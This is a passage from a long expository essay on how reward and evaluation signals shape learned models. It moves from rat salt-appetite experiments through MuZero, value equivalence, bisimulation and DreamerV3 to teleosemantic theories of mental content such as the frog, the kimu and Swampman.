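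The other pathway is innate. A Thought Assessor predicts that salt is about to arrive, and makes the same prediction whether or not the rat needs salt. The hardwired circuits receive this prediction along with signals about the body, and respond positively if the body lacks sodium and negatively if it has enough. The salt rats could use this pathway the first time they needed salt because they didn't have to learn anything new.

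Rats presumably have innate circuits that make drinking good when they are thirsty, but those circuits didn't help with the sugar-water lever. Byrnes suggests this is because predictions about the body fade very quickly when there is a delay or another step before the outcome, while predictions of valence extend further ahead. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the salt arrived as the lever went back into the wall. To get sugar water, a rat had to press a lever, walk to another part of the cage and open a flap. The thought of pressing the lever may have predicted drinking too weakly to trigger the innate response. In that case, separate parts of the rat's brain would have represented that a drink was coming and that drinking was good for a thirsty animal.

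He gives a human example. Someone's heart may race when a person she likes is about to ask her out. If that person first wants her to find a job, she may spend an evening checking the spelling in a job application because she hopes for a romance, but her heart won't race while she does it.

The rats at the flap fit this explanation well. A full rat kept pressing the lever because, while hungry, it had learned to value pressing, but it stopped when it came close enough to the food to predict eating. Byrnes points out that the flap might also have smelled of food. He says a more careful study in 1995 found that incentive learning had only a slight effect on actions with almost immediate results and a larger effect on actions further from the reward.

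Byrnes's account covers more of these results than the others do, but he developed it already knowing the results. Nobody has measured how quickly the proposed predictions fade, so he could adjust the rate to fit many outcomes. Salt may also be a special case. Robinson and Berridge cite earlier experiments in which rats that needed sodium immediately pressed a lever more if it had previously given them salt, but they also cite experiments in which rats did not seek salt until they had tasted it again. Differences in delay might explain this pattern, but so might differences in how much the lever acted as a cue.

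### Experiments that could separate the explanations

An experimenter could test the effect of distance by delivering a drink into the rat's mouth the instant it acts. Suppose hungry rats learn to push one lever left for sugar water and right for liquid food. Since both actions use the same lever, its appearance can't be a cue for only one of them. If the rats then become thirsty, Byrnes's account suggests that they should favour pushing left immediately. On Dickinson and Balleine's account, they should do so only after drinking the sugar water while thirsty.

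The salt experiment could also include a gap between the lever and the salt. If the gap were long enough, Byrnes would expect the lever to lose most of its sudden attraction, even though the lever was only a cue. A gap also makes learning harder, so for a fair comparison the rats would have to avoid the lever as strongly before the injections as they did without a gap.

Comparing two doses of salt could distinguish Zhang and colleagues' additive equation from homeostatic theory. Suppose one drink adds 2 to the rat's sodium level and another adds 6, with the set point at 10 as before. Under homeostatic theory, their rewards are −4 and −36 when sodium is at 10, so the smaller dose is less bad. When sodium is at 4, the rewards are 20 and 36, so the larger dose is better. Under the additive equation, the drop in sodium would raise the value of both cues by the same amount, and the smaller dose's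 cue would still have the higher value, unless $\kappa$ differed between them. The cue a rat chose when low on sodium, before tasting either drink in that state, would therefore be evidence for one theory over the other.

### A reward that arrives during digestion

In the cake example, the signal that made the cake matter began on the tongue. Weber, Yee and colleagues (2025) argue in *The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning* (Trends in Cognitive Sciences) that the critical signal for food comes later, during digestion, without the animal being aware of it. In their view, the primary reward that keeps an animal seeking a food is the body's evaluation of what the food has done for it, not the immediate pleasure of eating. That evaluation depends on the body's state when the animal ate.

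If they are right, the taste of cake is more like $s_4$ in the corridor, which had value because the reward came next. The evaluation signal still comes from outside the world model, but it starts in the gut and arrives long after the bite. This delay makes credit assignment harder, though taste can help by linking the meal to its later effects.

*In defense of pleasure* (Sung and Small, 2025) describes how an animal that becomes ill after a meal learns to avoid the food, while one that gains energy from it comes to like the flavour more. Sung and Small argue that a regular unhealthy diet dulls the body's internal signals, and that this contributes more to the obesity epidemic than pleasure does. *The gut-brain vagal axis governs mesolimbic dopamine dynamics and reward events* (2026) links dopamine and reward to signals that the vagus nerve carries from the gut to the brain.

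*The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* argues that flavour is the reward, although digestion changes a flavour's value. For example, people gradually learn to eat less of a flavour that comes with a lot of energy. Food delivered directly into the stomach generally doesn't reinforce an action unless the amount is large, partly because its effects come too slowly to reward each action separately. On this view, the brain learns from gut signals how rewarding a flavour should be.

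In the salt experiment, the rats wanted the lever before they had swallowed any salt while short of sodium, so they could not have learned to want it from the benefits of digesting salt. Something innate had to make the expected taste attractive to a rat that lacked sodium. Digestion could still affect whether the attraction lasts. Lithium chloride would be useful for testing this, because it tastes like the salt the rat needs but does not relieve the shortage.

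## MuZero: a model trained to keep only what bears on reward

The rats in the salt experiment could approach the lever at once because they remembered the taste it predicted, although that taste had always disgusted them. An engineer with limited computing power might prefer an agent without such memories, because a smaller model could leave out details that have never affected the reward and use the space for something else.

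MuZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind researchers published in 2020, learns a model on this principle. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, looked ahead using the exact rules of each game. MuZero has to learn its own model for this, but its training never requires the model to predict the board or the screen. He, Moerland and colleagues report in *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) that MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play at Go, chess and shogi and achieved state-of-the-art results on Atari games.

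### Three functions and three targets

MuZero's *representation function* $h$ turns the current situation $s_t$ into a latent state $z^0$, which is a list of numbers. Its *dynamics function* $g$ takes a latent state and an action and returns the next latent state and a predicted reward $u$. Its *prediction function* $f$ takes a latent state and returns a policy $p$, meaning a probability for each action, and a value $v$:

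$$z^0=h(s_t),\qquad (z^{k+1},u^k)=g(z^k,a_{t+k}),\qquad (p^k,v^k)=f(z^k)$$

To choose an action, MuZero runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*. Each simulation follows a promising sequence of actions through the model, adds one imagined position to the search tree, and uses the predicted value to evaluate that position. The predicted policy, called the *prior*, steers the search towards actions it rates as more probable. After a set number of simulations, MuZero picks an action at random, giving higher probability to those it tried more often.

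During training, MuZero takes a sequence of real play and runs its model through the same actions for a few steps. It compares each predicted reward with the reward it received, and each predicted policy with how often the search tried each action. The target for each predicted value is the discounted sum of the next $n$ real rewards and the search's value estimate for the position after them. This extends the one-step temporal-difference target from the corridor to $n$ steps. MuZero adds the three errors into a single loss and adjusts all three functions together to reduce it.

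No term in the loss compares a latent state with what the agent saw. In the corridor with the alternating lamp, $s_3$ leads to the same rewards whether the lamp is red or green, so MuZero could give both situations the same latent state without making any error.

### Models that also predict the picture

The Dreamer series of agents also predicts observations. The third version, DreamerV3, encodes each image as a latent state and predicts how that state will change after an action. A decoder then rebuilds the image from the latent state, and the loss measures how far the rebuilt image is from the real one. The model also predicts rewards, and the agent learns its policy from sequences the model generates. If the lamp were visible, an accurate Dreamer model would have to track its colour to get those pixels right.

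Predicting images gives the model something to learn from at every step, even when there is no reward, but it also uses capacity on details that may never matter. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) describes experiments in which MuZero also had to reconstruct its observations. The model became slightly more accurate, but MuZero's behaviour didn't change qualitatively. The extra information seems to have made little difference for an agent with one fixed reward.

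Both approaches remained influential in 2025, when *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues) cited MuZero and DreamerV3 among the agents whose explicit models had brought impressive results. Since then, interest has grown in models that generate video or predict observations and actions together, which are closer to Dreamer in this respect. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (October 2026) describes how such work has made it harder to distinguish between predicting the world, simulating it and generating actions. It says that what a model should contain depends on "what information is useful for prediction and decision-making".

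### When two models count as the same

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea of usefulness precise. Their definition uses the *Bellman update*, the calculation that the corridor agent repeated in its backward sweep. For a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that gives a number to each state, the update is

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r+\gamma v(s')\,\big]$$

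The expectation is over the actions that $\pi$ might choose and the states $s'$ that might follow. A model's version of the update, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$, uses predicted rewards and transitions. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$ if, for every policy in $\Pi$, their updates give the same result on every function in $\mathcal{V}$. A planner that used only those policies and functions would get the same results from either model.

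Each combination of a policy and a function tests a model, so larger sets of policies and functions leave fewer models that pass. A world with three states, two actions and known rewards has six combinations of state and action. For each combination, a model assigns a probability to each of the three possible next states. These probabilities must add up to 1, so two of them are free to vary, which gives the model 12 free numbers in total.

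Suppose $\Pi$ contains policies that try each action in each state. If the only function in $\mathcal{V}$ gives 1 to the first state and 0 to the others, a model passes if it has the right probability of reaching the first state. It can split the remaining probability in any way between the other two, which leaves six free numbers. Adding a function that gives 1 only to the second state fixes those six numbers, so only the true model passes.

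Grimm and colleagues prove the same for any finite world. If the sets contain every possible policy and function, only a perfect description of the environment passes, and if the agent can't represent one, no model passes. They also show that a model that passes with two functions will pass with any weighted sum of them, so adding those sums to the set doesn't make the test stricter.

### A bad forecast that picks the right action

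The researchers give an example in which a worse predictor makes a better planner. The world has three states, A, B and C, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for every step that ends in A. From B or C it always returns to A. In A it has two actions. The first keeps it in A 60% of the time and sends it to B 40% of the time. The second keeps it in A 40% of the time, sends it to B 20% of the time and sends it to C 40% of the time. The agent should therefore always choose the first action in A.

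The agent's model is too simple to represent this world. For each action in A, it must give A and C the same probability. It can describe the second action perfectly but has to compromise on the first:

| First action, from A | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real probabilities | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Model fitted to predict transitions | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Model fitted to match updates | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

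The model in the middle row gives the observed transitions the highest probability it can. But it puts the chance of staying in A at 0.3, below the 0.4 of the second action, so the agent picks the second action and collects a reward on 62.5% of its steps instead of the possible 71% or so.

The model in the bottom row came from matching updates for a function that gives 1 to A and 0 to the other states. It is a terrible forecast because it rules out a move that happens 40% of the time and predicts one that never happens. It still leads to the right action, because the choice depends only on how often the agent stays in A. B and C always have the same value, so confusing them does no harm.

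Grimm and colleagues then tested the principle on larger problems. In Catch, the agent moves a paddle to meet a falling ball. In Four Rooms, it walks to a rewarding square, and one move in ten goes astray. They collected a million transitions by acting at random, fitted a model of limited capacity, planned with it, and tested the resulting policy in the real environment. Models fitted for value equivalence outperformed those fitted to predict transitions in all the comparisons the researchers highlighted, especially when capacity was most limited.

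In some of these tests, the functions in $\mathcal{V}$ were the true value functions of randomly generated policies. This gave the value-equivalent models an advantage, because an agent wouldn't normally know those functions in advance. But they also outperformed the other models in Catch and in a pole-balancing task when the researchers chose functions from those that the agent itself could represent, which requires no advance knowledge of the right values.

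### Values for every policy

The definition can still require a model to predict the lamp's colour, even though the colour doesn't affect the reward of any policy in the corridor. This happens if someone adds to $\mathcal{V}$ a function that gives 1 when the lamp is red and 0 when it is green.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) removed this problem by testing models only on real value functions. A model is *properly value equivalent* for a set of policies if each policy has the same value in the model as in the environment. The values in the corridor never depend on the lamp, so a model can predict anything about the lamp's colour and still pass, even when the set contains every policy.

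They prove that such a model is enough for planning. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. If the model gives the right values for every deterministic policy, the best policy in the model is also best in the environment. The condition has to cover all of them because the model could undervalue a policy that was left out, and that policy might be the best one.

A model can pass this test and still describe the environment wrongly. In one properly value-equivalent model of Four Rooms, the agent often moves diagonally, which the real environment doesn't allow. The model's errors balance out, so every policy still has the correct value. The rewards therefore don't determine which world the model describes. MuZero's states are also connected to the world through the representation function, which computes them from the agent's observations. But two situations that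 share a latent state might look different, and the training targets don't determine whether that state is about one of them, both, or only future rewards.

Grimm and colleagues also related MuZero's loss to proper value equivalence. They simplified the loss to squared errors in reward and value and assumed that errors in the value estimates are reasonably smooth. Under these conditions, the square of the model's error in proper value equivalence is at most a constant multiple of MuZero's average loss, so reducing the loss pushes that error down too. However, this holds only for the policy MuZero is currently following, while the guarantee about planning requires proper value equivalence for all deterministic policies.

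To widen the set, the researchers stored some of MuZero's past policies with their value estimates and trained the model to predict those estimates accurately as well. This gave a small but significant improvement in the median score on 57 Atari games. The test used 500 million frames of play, compared with 20 billion in the original MuZero result, so it doesn't show whether the benefit would last through a full training run.

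### When the lamp starts to pay

A new reward can also take an agent outside the set its model covers. Suppose the corridor again gives a reward only when the episode starts with a red lamp. If MuZero has merged the colours, its best single estimate for $s_1$ is the average of the two correct values, 0.729 and 0, which is about 0.36.

The mistake matters if the agent has a choice, such as taking a reward of 0.5 at the start instead of walking. An agent whose latent state includes the colour should walk on red and take the 0.5 on green, for an average reward of about 0.61. An agent without that information will always take the 0.5. More planning won't help it, because every sequence it imagines starts from a state without the colour.

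MuZero can recover by training on the new reward, because its reward predictions will keep failing until the representation function learns to distinguish the lamp's colours. It may also have kept the colour by accident, since the loss doesn't penalize storing useless information.

### Testing MuZero on unfamiliar play

Jinke He and colleagues tested what happens when the reward stays the same but the policy changes. They trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole, 30 on Lunar Lander, where it lands a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the total reward each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total reward those actions would actually earn.

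For the agents' own policies, the models were very accurate over a step or two but got worse over longer sequences, and they weren't fully value equivalent even for those policies. The less likely an agent was to choose a sequence, the larger its model's error tended to be. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also gave very inaccurate value estimates for the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits what planning can achieve, since a search is unlikely to find a good policy if the model's estimates don't reflect how good it is.

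Another experiment measured how much the models helped the agents plan. The researchers removed the value predictions from the search and instead judged each position by simulating random play from it. They also ran a "free search" that ignored the prior and treated all actions alike at the start. Free search could find good actions with the real rules of the environment. With the learned model, it worked partly in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

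When the prior guided the search, planning with the learned model improved on the prior alone in the first two tasks, though by much less than planning with the real rules. In Breakout it did not improve on the prior. He and colleagues conclude that the prior saves time and also keeps the search among familiar actions, where the model is more reliable.

If so, MuZero's success may come less from looking ahead than its design suggests. He and colleagues speculate that the model mainly gives MuZero a richer way of computing policies and values. They cite *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, which found that planning helps MuZero mostly during training, by producing better data and targets, and adds little afterwards in most tasks. But they tested only three environments, and used sequences of at most ten steps when they measured the errors against the agents'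 own policies. They also leave open whether a model that reconstructs observations would evaluate unfamiliar policies more accurately.

### A distance measured in rewards

MuZero merges situations as a side effect of its loss. Researchers can instead specify how similar two situations are and train the representation to match. A common choice is the *bisimulation metric*, which compares states by their immediate rewards and by where they lead:

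$$d(x,y)=\max_a\Big[\,|r(x,a)-r(y,a)|+\gamma\,W_d\big(P(\cdot\mid x,a),\,P(\cdot\mid y,a)\big)\Big]$$

Here $P(\cdot\mid x,a)$ gives the probability of each next state after action $a$ in state $x$. $W_d$ is the smallest average distance, measured by $d$, that probability must move to turn one distribution of next states into the other. If every action has one certain result, $W_d$ is the distance between the two next states. Because $d$ appears in its own definition, a program starts with a guess for the distance between every pair of states and applies the formula repeatedly until the distances converge.

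In the corridor, $s_4$ is at a distance of 1 from the final state, because one gives a reward of 1 and the other gives none. The distance between $s_3$ and $s_4$ is $1+0.9\times1=1.9$, because their rewards differ now and will differ again after one step. But $s_3$ with a red lamp is at a distance of 0 from $s_3$ with a green lamp, because the rewards are the same at every step, so a representation that follows the metric can leave out the lamp.

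The metric is stricter than a comparison of values. A state that gives a reward of 0.9 immediately and a state that gives a reward of 1 one step later both have a value of 0.9 with this discount, yet the distance between them is 1.8. Grimm and colleagues also point out in *Proper Value Equivalence* that bisimulation guides how an agent represents states, while proper value equivalence concerns the model it learns once it has a representation.

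The metric fails to separate states if the agent hasn't found any reward yet. The first term in the formula is then 0 for every pair, leaving only 0.9 times the distance between the next states. Each round of updates therefore cuts the largest distance by at least a tenth. If every two states start at a distance of 1, no distance is above about 0.005 after 50 rounds. The only stable solution is a distance of 0 between all states, and a representation trained to match it can map the whole corridor to a single point.

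The calculation is correct, since states that never lead to reward don't differ in reward. But the agent may need to tell the start of the corridor from the end to explore it and find the reward. MuZero has a similar weakness, because without rewards its reward and value targets do little to train it to distinguish one place from another. Dreamer would still learn the layout from the images, as the successor representation could from visits alone. One remedy is to train the model to predict observations as well. Another is to reward exploration or prediction itself, though that can attract the agent to noise.

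### A cheetah against a coloured wall

Predicting observations causes the opposite problem when the scenery is complicated. Hutson, Kauvar and Haber, in *Policy-shaped prediction* (2024), tested this with two simulated robots, a cheetah that has to run and a one-legged hopper that has to stand. Behind the robot they placed a grid of coloured squares that changed at every step. The agent's last action and the time since the episode began determined which of 2,500 backgrounds appeared. An agent could therefore learn to predict the background perfectly, but this would never help it run or stand.

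DreamerV3 learned to reproduce the background accurately but not the cheetah. It blurred the animal in some images and replaced it with background in others, especially when the result of a movement was uncertain. The loss weights every pixel equally, and the background fills most of the picture.

Random backgrounds did less damage, since a model can't reduce its errors by learning to predict something unpredictable. Three other model-based methods, all designed to cope with distractions, also did badly with the predictable background. Many such methods assume that distractions are unrelated to the agent's actions, which wasn't true here. DrQv2, an agent without a world model, did fairly well. It learns to process images as part of learning its policy, so the task shapes what it extracts from them.

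Hutson and colleagues changed DreamerV3's loss to give more weight to the pixels that affect its actions. For each pixel, they calculated how much a small change would alter the action the policy chose. They averaged the results over each object in the image, using a separate program to find the objects, because the raw figures were noisy. The weight for a pixel is

$$W''=0.9\,W'+0.1$$

where $W'$ is the average for its object, scaled so that the mean over the whole image is 1. They also discouraged the image encoder from storing the agent's previous action, which the model receives separately. The researchers report that this roughly doubled robustness to the difficult backgrounds, with similar performance when there were no distractions. With videos of driving in the background, it improved on DreamerV3 consistently, while the results of the other methods varied more.

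These weights work like the ones in the weather model's loss, except that the policy sets them. The model therefore learns to represent in detail what already affects the agent's choices. This could become circular, because if the policy ignores an object, the model may learn little about it, and the agent may then never discover that the object is useful. The constant 0.1 guards against this by keeping some weight on everything. Without it, the researchers warn, the agent can get stuck with both a bad policy and a bad model.

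They ran each method only three times per task, and their own method's results varied a good deal between runs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. They didn't test MuZero. DreamerV3's failure is clearer, because the reconstructed images show what its model had learned.

### Agents with many goals

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that is good at enough different tasks must have a model of its environment. They show that anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to a wide range of goals can work out an approximate version of that model. For these agents, the result contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that an intelligent agent might not need a model because it can consult the world itself.

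The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states, which the agent observes fully, and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Instead of a reward, the agent receives a goal, which is either a sequence such as "go to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher" or a choice between several such sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

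The agent must be competent at every goal up to some depth $n$. Competence depends on a failure rate $\delta$, which compares the agent with the best possible one. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, this agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The theorem makes no assumption about how the agent works inside, except that its policy is deterministic. If $P$ is the real probability that an action leads from one state to another and $\hat P$ is the estimate recovered from the agent's policy, then for any $n$ above 1

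$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition that happens half the time and a failure rate of 0.1, the model's error is at most about 0.11 when the agent can handle goals of depth 50, and about 0.02 at a depth of 1,000. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 would need a model accurate to about 0.02 if it could handle goals of depth 10,000. The bound is less informative for rare events, so a competent agent can still know little about them. If a transition happens 1% of the time, the error at depth 50 could be 0.02, which is twice the probability.

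The proof uses goals that resemble bets. Suppose pressing a button lights a lamp 30% of the time. The agent has to press it 99 times, and it can succeed either by getting the light at most $r$ times or by getting it more than $r$ times. The proof sets up the goal so that the agent's actions show which it is aiming for. When $r$ is small, an ideal agent will aim for more than $r$. It switches when $r$ reaches 30, the median number of lights, and this reveals that the probability is about 0.3. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise.

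No such method works for an agent that is only good at immediate goals. The agent needs to know which action is most likely to produce the result it wants next, but not how likely that result is. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on these goals reveals nothing definite about the transition probabilities.

They also tested a version of their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their errors shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. It may therefore be possible in practice to recover an accurate model from a system that is good at most goals, though this environment was tiny.

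The theorem doesn't conflict with MuZero's narrow model, because MuZero learns to pursue a single reward. An agent can walk the corridor perfectly without knowing anything about the lamp. But if it can also wait and turn round, and has to be good at goals such as "be in $s_2$ when the lamp is green, then in $s_4$ when it is red", it can't succeed reliably unless its behaviour takes account of how the lamp changes. Requiring an agent to do more limits what its model can leave out, much as larger sets of policies and functions narrowed the choice of value-equivalent models.

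Richens and colleagues add that their theorem shows only that the agent's policy contains the information. It doesn't show that the agent plans with a model, or settle what the agent knows in any deeper sense. Their recovery method also has to be given its list of states, because each goal specifies which states count as success. The method can recover how the lamp behaves, but the people who write the goals decide what counts as the lamp being green.

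The original proof covers only environments the agent can see in full. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their surroundings. In either case, having the information doesn't make it relevant to every task. If an agent that could meet any goal involving the lamp were asked only to reach the end of the corridor, it would walk there whatever colour the lamp was.

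## A frog catching flies: does success give a representation its meaning?

MuZero's rewards shape its latent states without determining what those states are about. Philosophers discuss the same problem using a simpler case, a frog catching flies. When something small and dark moves past the frog, cells in its visual system become active and the frog darts out its tongue. In a pond, this usually catches an insect. The cells' activity is relevant because it triggers the tongue strike, but it could represent a fly, food or just a dark speck.

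The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that if a representation were about whatever causes it, nobody could ever misrepresent anything. Suppose someone sees crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. Her representation would then be about both cats and crumpled paper, so she wouldn't have made a mistake. Any other apparent error would likewise only widen what the representation was about.

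Teleosemantic theories avoid this by appealing to *functions*. A heart both pumps and thumps, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped ancestors with hearts survive and reproduce. A diseased heart still has this function even when it can't pump. Similarly, a representation can have the function of corresponding to cats and fail to do so on a particular occasion. These theories usually derive functions from natural selection, though some proponents also count learning by reward. If they are right, an evaluation signal can make a representation matter and, through a history of successes, also determine what it is about.

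### What the frog needs and what its eyes detect

Ruth Millikan, who published one of the first such theories in 1984, starts from the *consumer* of a representation, the system that uses it. In the frog, the consumer is the prey-catching system, which uses the signal from the eyes. That system spread because it fed frogs, and it could feed them only when there was food where they snapped. So on her account, the signal means that there is food where the frog snaps. Likewise, when a beaver slaps the water with its tail and others dive, the slap means danger, because diving helped earlier beavers only when danger was near.

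A signal can be wrong most of the time and still keep this kind of meaning. *Reliable misrepresentation and teleosemantics* (2014) describes cockroaches, whose hairs detect moving air. If the air moves fast enough, a set of neurons fires and the cockroach flees. On Millikan's theory, the firing means roughly that a predator is around. Suppose only one gust in 50 comes from a predator, fleeing uses 1 unit of energy, and ignoring a predator is as harmful as losing 1,000 units. Ignoring a gust is then as harmful, on average, as losing 20 units, so selection favours cockroaches that flee every time, even though 49 of every 50 alarms are false.

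Other accounts focus on what the signal carries information about. Fred Dretske proposed that a representation is about what it has the function of indicating. For example, some ocean bacteria have tiny internal magnets that point them towards magnetic north, which leads them down to sediment with little oxygen. Someone with a bar magnet can lead them up to their deaths instead. Dretske thought their function didn't settle whether the bacteria are then misrepresenting where the oxygen is low or correctly representing the local magnetic field. He suggested for a time that definite content requires learning, because if an animal can keep learning new ways to detect something, there is no fixed list of cues that its representation could be about instead. Barry Loewer objected that the animal stops learning when it dies, so the list is fixed after all.

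Karen Neander bases a representation's meaning on what selection shaped the system that produces it to respond to. A frog's eyes respond to size, darkness and movement. They can't respond to nutrients, so selection can't have favoured them for doing so. On her account, the signal therefore means that something small, dark and moving is there. The eyes also respond to light, but only as a means of responding to the object that reflects it. Neander uses this to explain why the signal is about the object and not the light.

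The two accounts classify errors differently. A healthy frog will snap at a black bead that rolls past, and frogs with certain brain damage will also snap at an experimenter's hand or their own limbs.

| What the frog snaps at | Millikan | Neander |
|---|---|---|
| A fly | Correct | Correct |
| A black bead | Error | Correct |
| Its own leg | Error | Error |

A commenter on *Misrepresentation as a barrier for interp*, a post about interpreting what AI models represent, proposed explaining error without appealing to functions. On this proposal, if someone sees a cow at night and the neurons she uses for horses become active, she is mistaken only if this leads her to make bad predictions, such as about what a torch would show. This suits a world model, which already makes predictions. But a frog may predict nothing about the bead before swallowing it, and then the proposal implies that the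 frog wouldn't be wrong about it.

### Flies, food and dark specks

Jerry Fodor argued that a history of success can't settle whether a frog's representation means "fly" or "small dark moving speck". If every such speck in the frog's pond was a fly, snapping at specks brought the same meals as snapping at flies. Selection favored both equally, and we could describe the frog's function either way.

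Defenders usually reply that selection depends on causes. Hearts thump as well as pump, but only the pumping kept animals alive. This reply rules out properties that merely accompany success, but it doesn't settle the frog's case, because the speck's darkness and movement triggered the snap and its nutrients fed the frog, so both contributed to the frog's survival. Neander gives the example of a gene that alters an antelope's haemoglobin. The antelope takes up more oxygen, so it can climb to richer pasture, which makes it healthier and more likely to reproduce. Selection favoured the gene for all of these effects, so each seems to be part of its function.

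Millikan can say that the frog's signal means food, because the prey-catching system needed food to succeed. But it needed other things too, since an infected fly would have harmed the frog and a nearby crow might have eaten the frog. Critics say that her theory therefore makes the signal mean something like "uninfected food with no crow nearby".

Paul Pietroski added a story about imaginary creatures called kimu. They are colour-blind until a mutation lets some of them detect red, which they enjoy. Each morning these kimu climb a hill to see something red, such as the sunrise, and so escape the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it helps kimu avoid the snorf. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's inner state means that there are fewer snorf this way, and she accepts this result. Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and would walk into a crowd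 of them to reach a red flag. The story involves two evaluations, since the kimu's enjoyment rewards finding red while natural selection rewards avoiding snorf. A theory that bases content on success therefore has to specify which kind of success determines content.

Neander's theory implies that the kimu represents red, but it has trouble with things that the senses can't respond to. For example, tomorrow can't have caused anyone's thoughts about it. She therefore limits the theory to perception, so some other theory has to explain most human concepts. Nicholas Agar combines the candidate contents, so that the frog represents small, dark, moving food. This includes everything that helped the frog, but it is more complicated than the content that either Millikan or Neander attributes to the frog.

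David Papineau accepts that content is indeterminate in animals without beliefs and desires. To explain how human thoughts become more definite, he starts with desires. He holds that a desire is about the effect for which selection favoured it, and a belief is about whatever must be true for the resulting action to satisfy the desire. If a desire for food sends someone to the fridge, her belief is that there is food in the fridge. On this view, beliefs get their reference from what a person wants. However, people can want sex without wanting babies, even if the desire spread because it produced babies.

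An engineer could add inedible beads to a frog-like robot's training so that the training signal distinguishes food from other specks. Even then, the signal may fit more than one concept.

### Symbols optimized to be accurate

Abram Demski, who works on AI safety, defends a version of teleosemantics that doesn't depend on biology. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, he holds that something means what it has been optimized to reflect. Evolution can do the optimizing, but so can a person or a training algorithm. The theory therefore applies directly to language models, although *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that current ones have trouble meeting its requirement for a history of selection.

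On Demski's account, a map is about a city because the mapmaker changed the map to fit the city. Information alone can't explain why the city isn't also about the map, since each carries the same amount of information about the other. If a planner moved a street to fit a drawing, the drawing would be an instruction to the builders, not a description of the street.

Demski distinguishes optimizing for accuracy from optimizing for usefulness. Accurate beliefs help with most goals, so agents with many different goals will try to be accurate. He thinks a belief gets its meaning from this effort, even when the agent wants accuracy for some further purpose. Suppose the evidence supports a 30% chance of rain, but a farmer tells herself 60% because that gets her out of bed. She chose the number for its effect on her, so it doesn't function as a belief about the weather. The cockroach's alarm is a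 harder case, because selection favoured fleeing over being right about predators.

By contrast, a process that optimized only for accuracy would still produce beliefs. Demski thinks such a process would be odd, because it is hard to see how it would arise without some larger goal. A weather model, considered apart from the people who built it, comes close. Its training fits its forecasts to recorded rain, which could make them about rain, but nothing in the model makes rain more important than cloud texture. MuZero's reward predictions also have a target to match, but its latent states have no target of their own, so Demski's definition leaves it unclear what those states are about.

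Lies seem to be a counterexample, because a liar who says that the sun is green today hasn't chosen her words to fit the sun. Demski answers that society works to keep words accurate by correcting people who misuse them and discouraging lies. If he called a hose a "wire", he would mean hose, but the word would still mean wire, and someone would correct him.

### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that particles in a swamp happened to collide and form an exact physical copy of him, called Swampman. Swampman could go to Davidson's house and talk to his friends, who would notice nothing unusual. But evolution didn't produce Swampman, and he has never learned anything. If content depends on a history of selection, his thoughts aren't about anything, which many people find hard to believe.

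Dretske tried to weaken this intuition by imagining a storm in a junkyard that produces an exact replica of his old car, except that the needle of its fuel gauge doesn't move. Nobody made the gauge to measure fuel, so it hasn't failed to do anything, even though we might call it broken. Millikan and Neander instead compare content to water. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had different molecules wouldn't be water, and they think an imaginary man likewise can't refute a theory about what thoughts are in real animals.

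This reply is harder to accept if Swampman is conscious. Suppose his brain gives him a sensation of red, as Davidson's would have. It then seems to him that he is seeing something red, and this experience appears to be about something. A defender of the reply has to deny that he has the sensation, or explain how it can seem to him that he is seeing something red without his being right or wrong about it.

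James Diacoumis, a reader, raised Swampman as an objection to Demski's version. Demski replied by distinguishing two senses of "optimized". A thing is optimized in the historical sense if some process in its past optimized it, and in the structural sense if we can predict it well by assuming that it is optimized. For example, we can predict a chess grandmaster's moves by assuming that she wants to win.

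Swampman's thoughts have meaning in the structural sense, but so would drifting gas particles that happened to spell out "1+1=2". The historical sense excludes both the gas and Swampman's first thoughts. Demski adds that Swampman's brain is itself an optimizer. Once he looks around and corrects his beliefs, they acquire a history and can begin to refer, whereas the gas disperses at once. On this view, a belief about the tree in front of him might gain meaning within seconds, but nothing in the swamp could give meaning to his apparent memories of Davidson's childhood. Demski thinks there is a reasonable case for either sense and doesn't choose between them.

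Diacoumis objects that the structural sense gives up teleosemantics, since history no longer determines content. He suggests that content instead needs a system that produces a signal and one that uses it, like the frog's eyes and tongue. Swampman has such systems and the gas doesn't. But Diacoumis admits that several possible users might explain the same signal equally well, with no history to determine which is right, so the frog's indeterminacy would return in a new form.

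### An organism's estimate of its own fitness

van Hateren (2015), in *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized*, in artificial agents, proposes that organisms contain a general evaluation signal that also gives their symbols meaning. An organism's real fitness, $f_{\text{true}}$, is the rate at which it can expect to reproduce. This changes from moment to moment, falling when food is scarce and reaching zero at death. The organism also forms an estimate, $f_{\text{est}}$, which isn't a single measurable quantity in the body but is spread across many processes.

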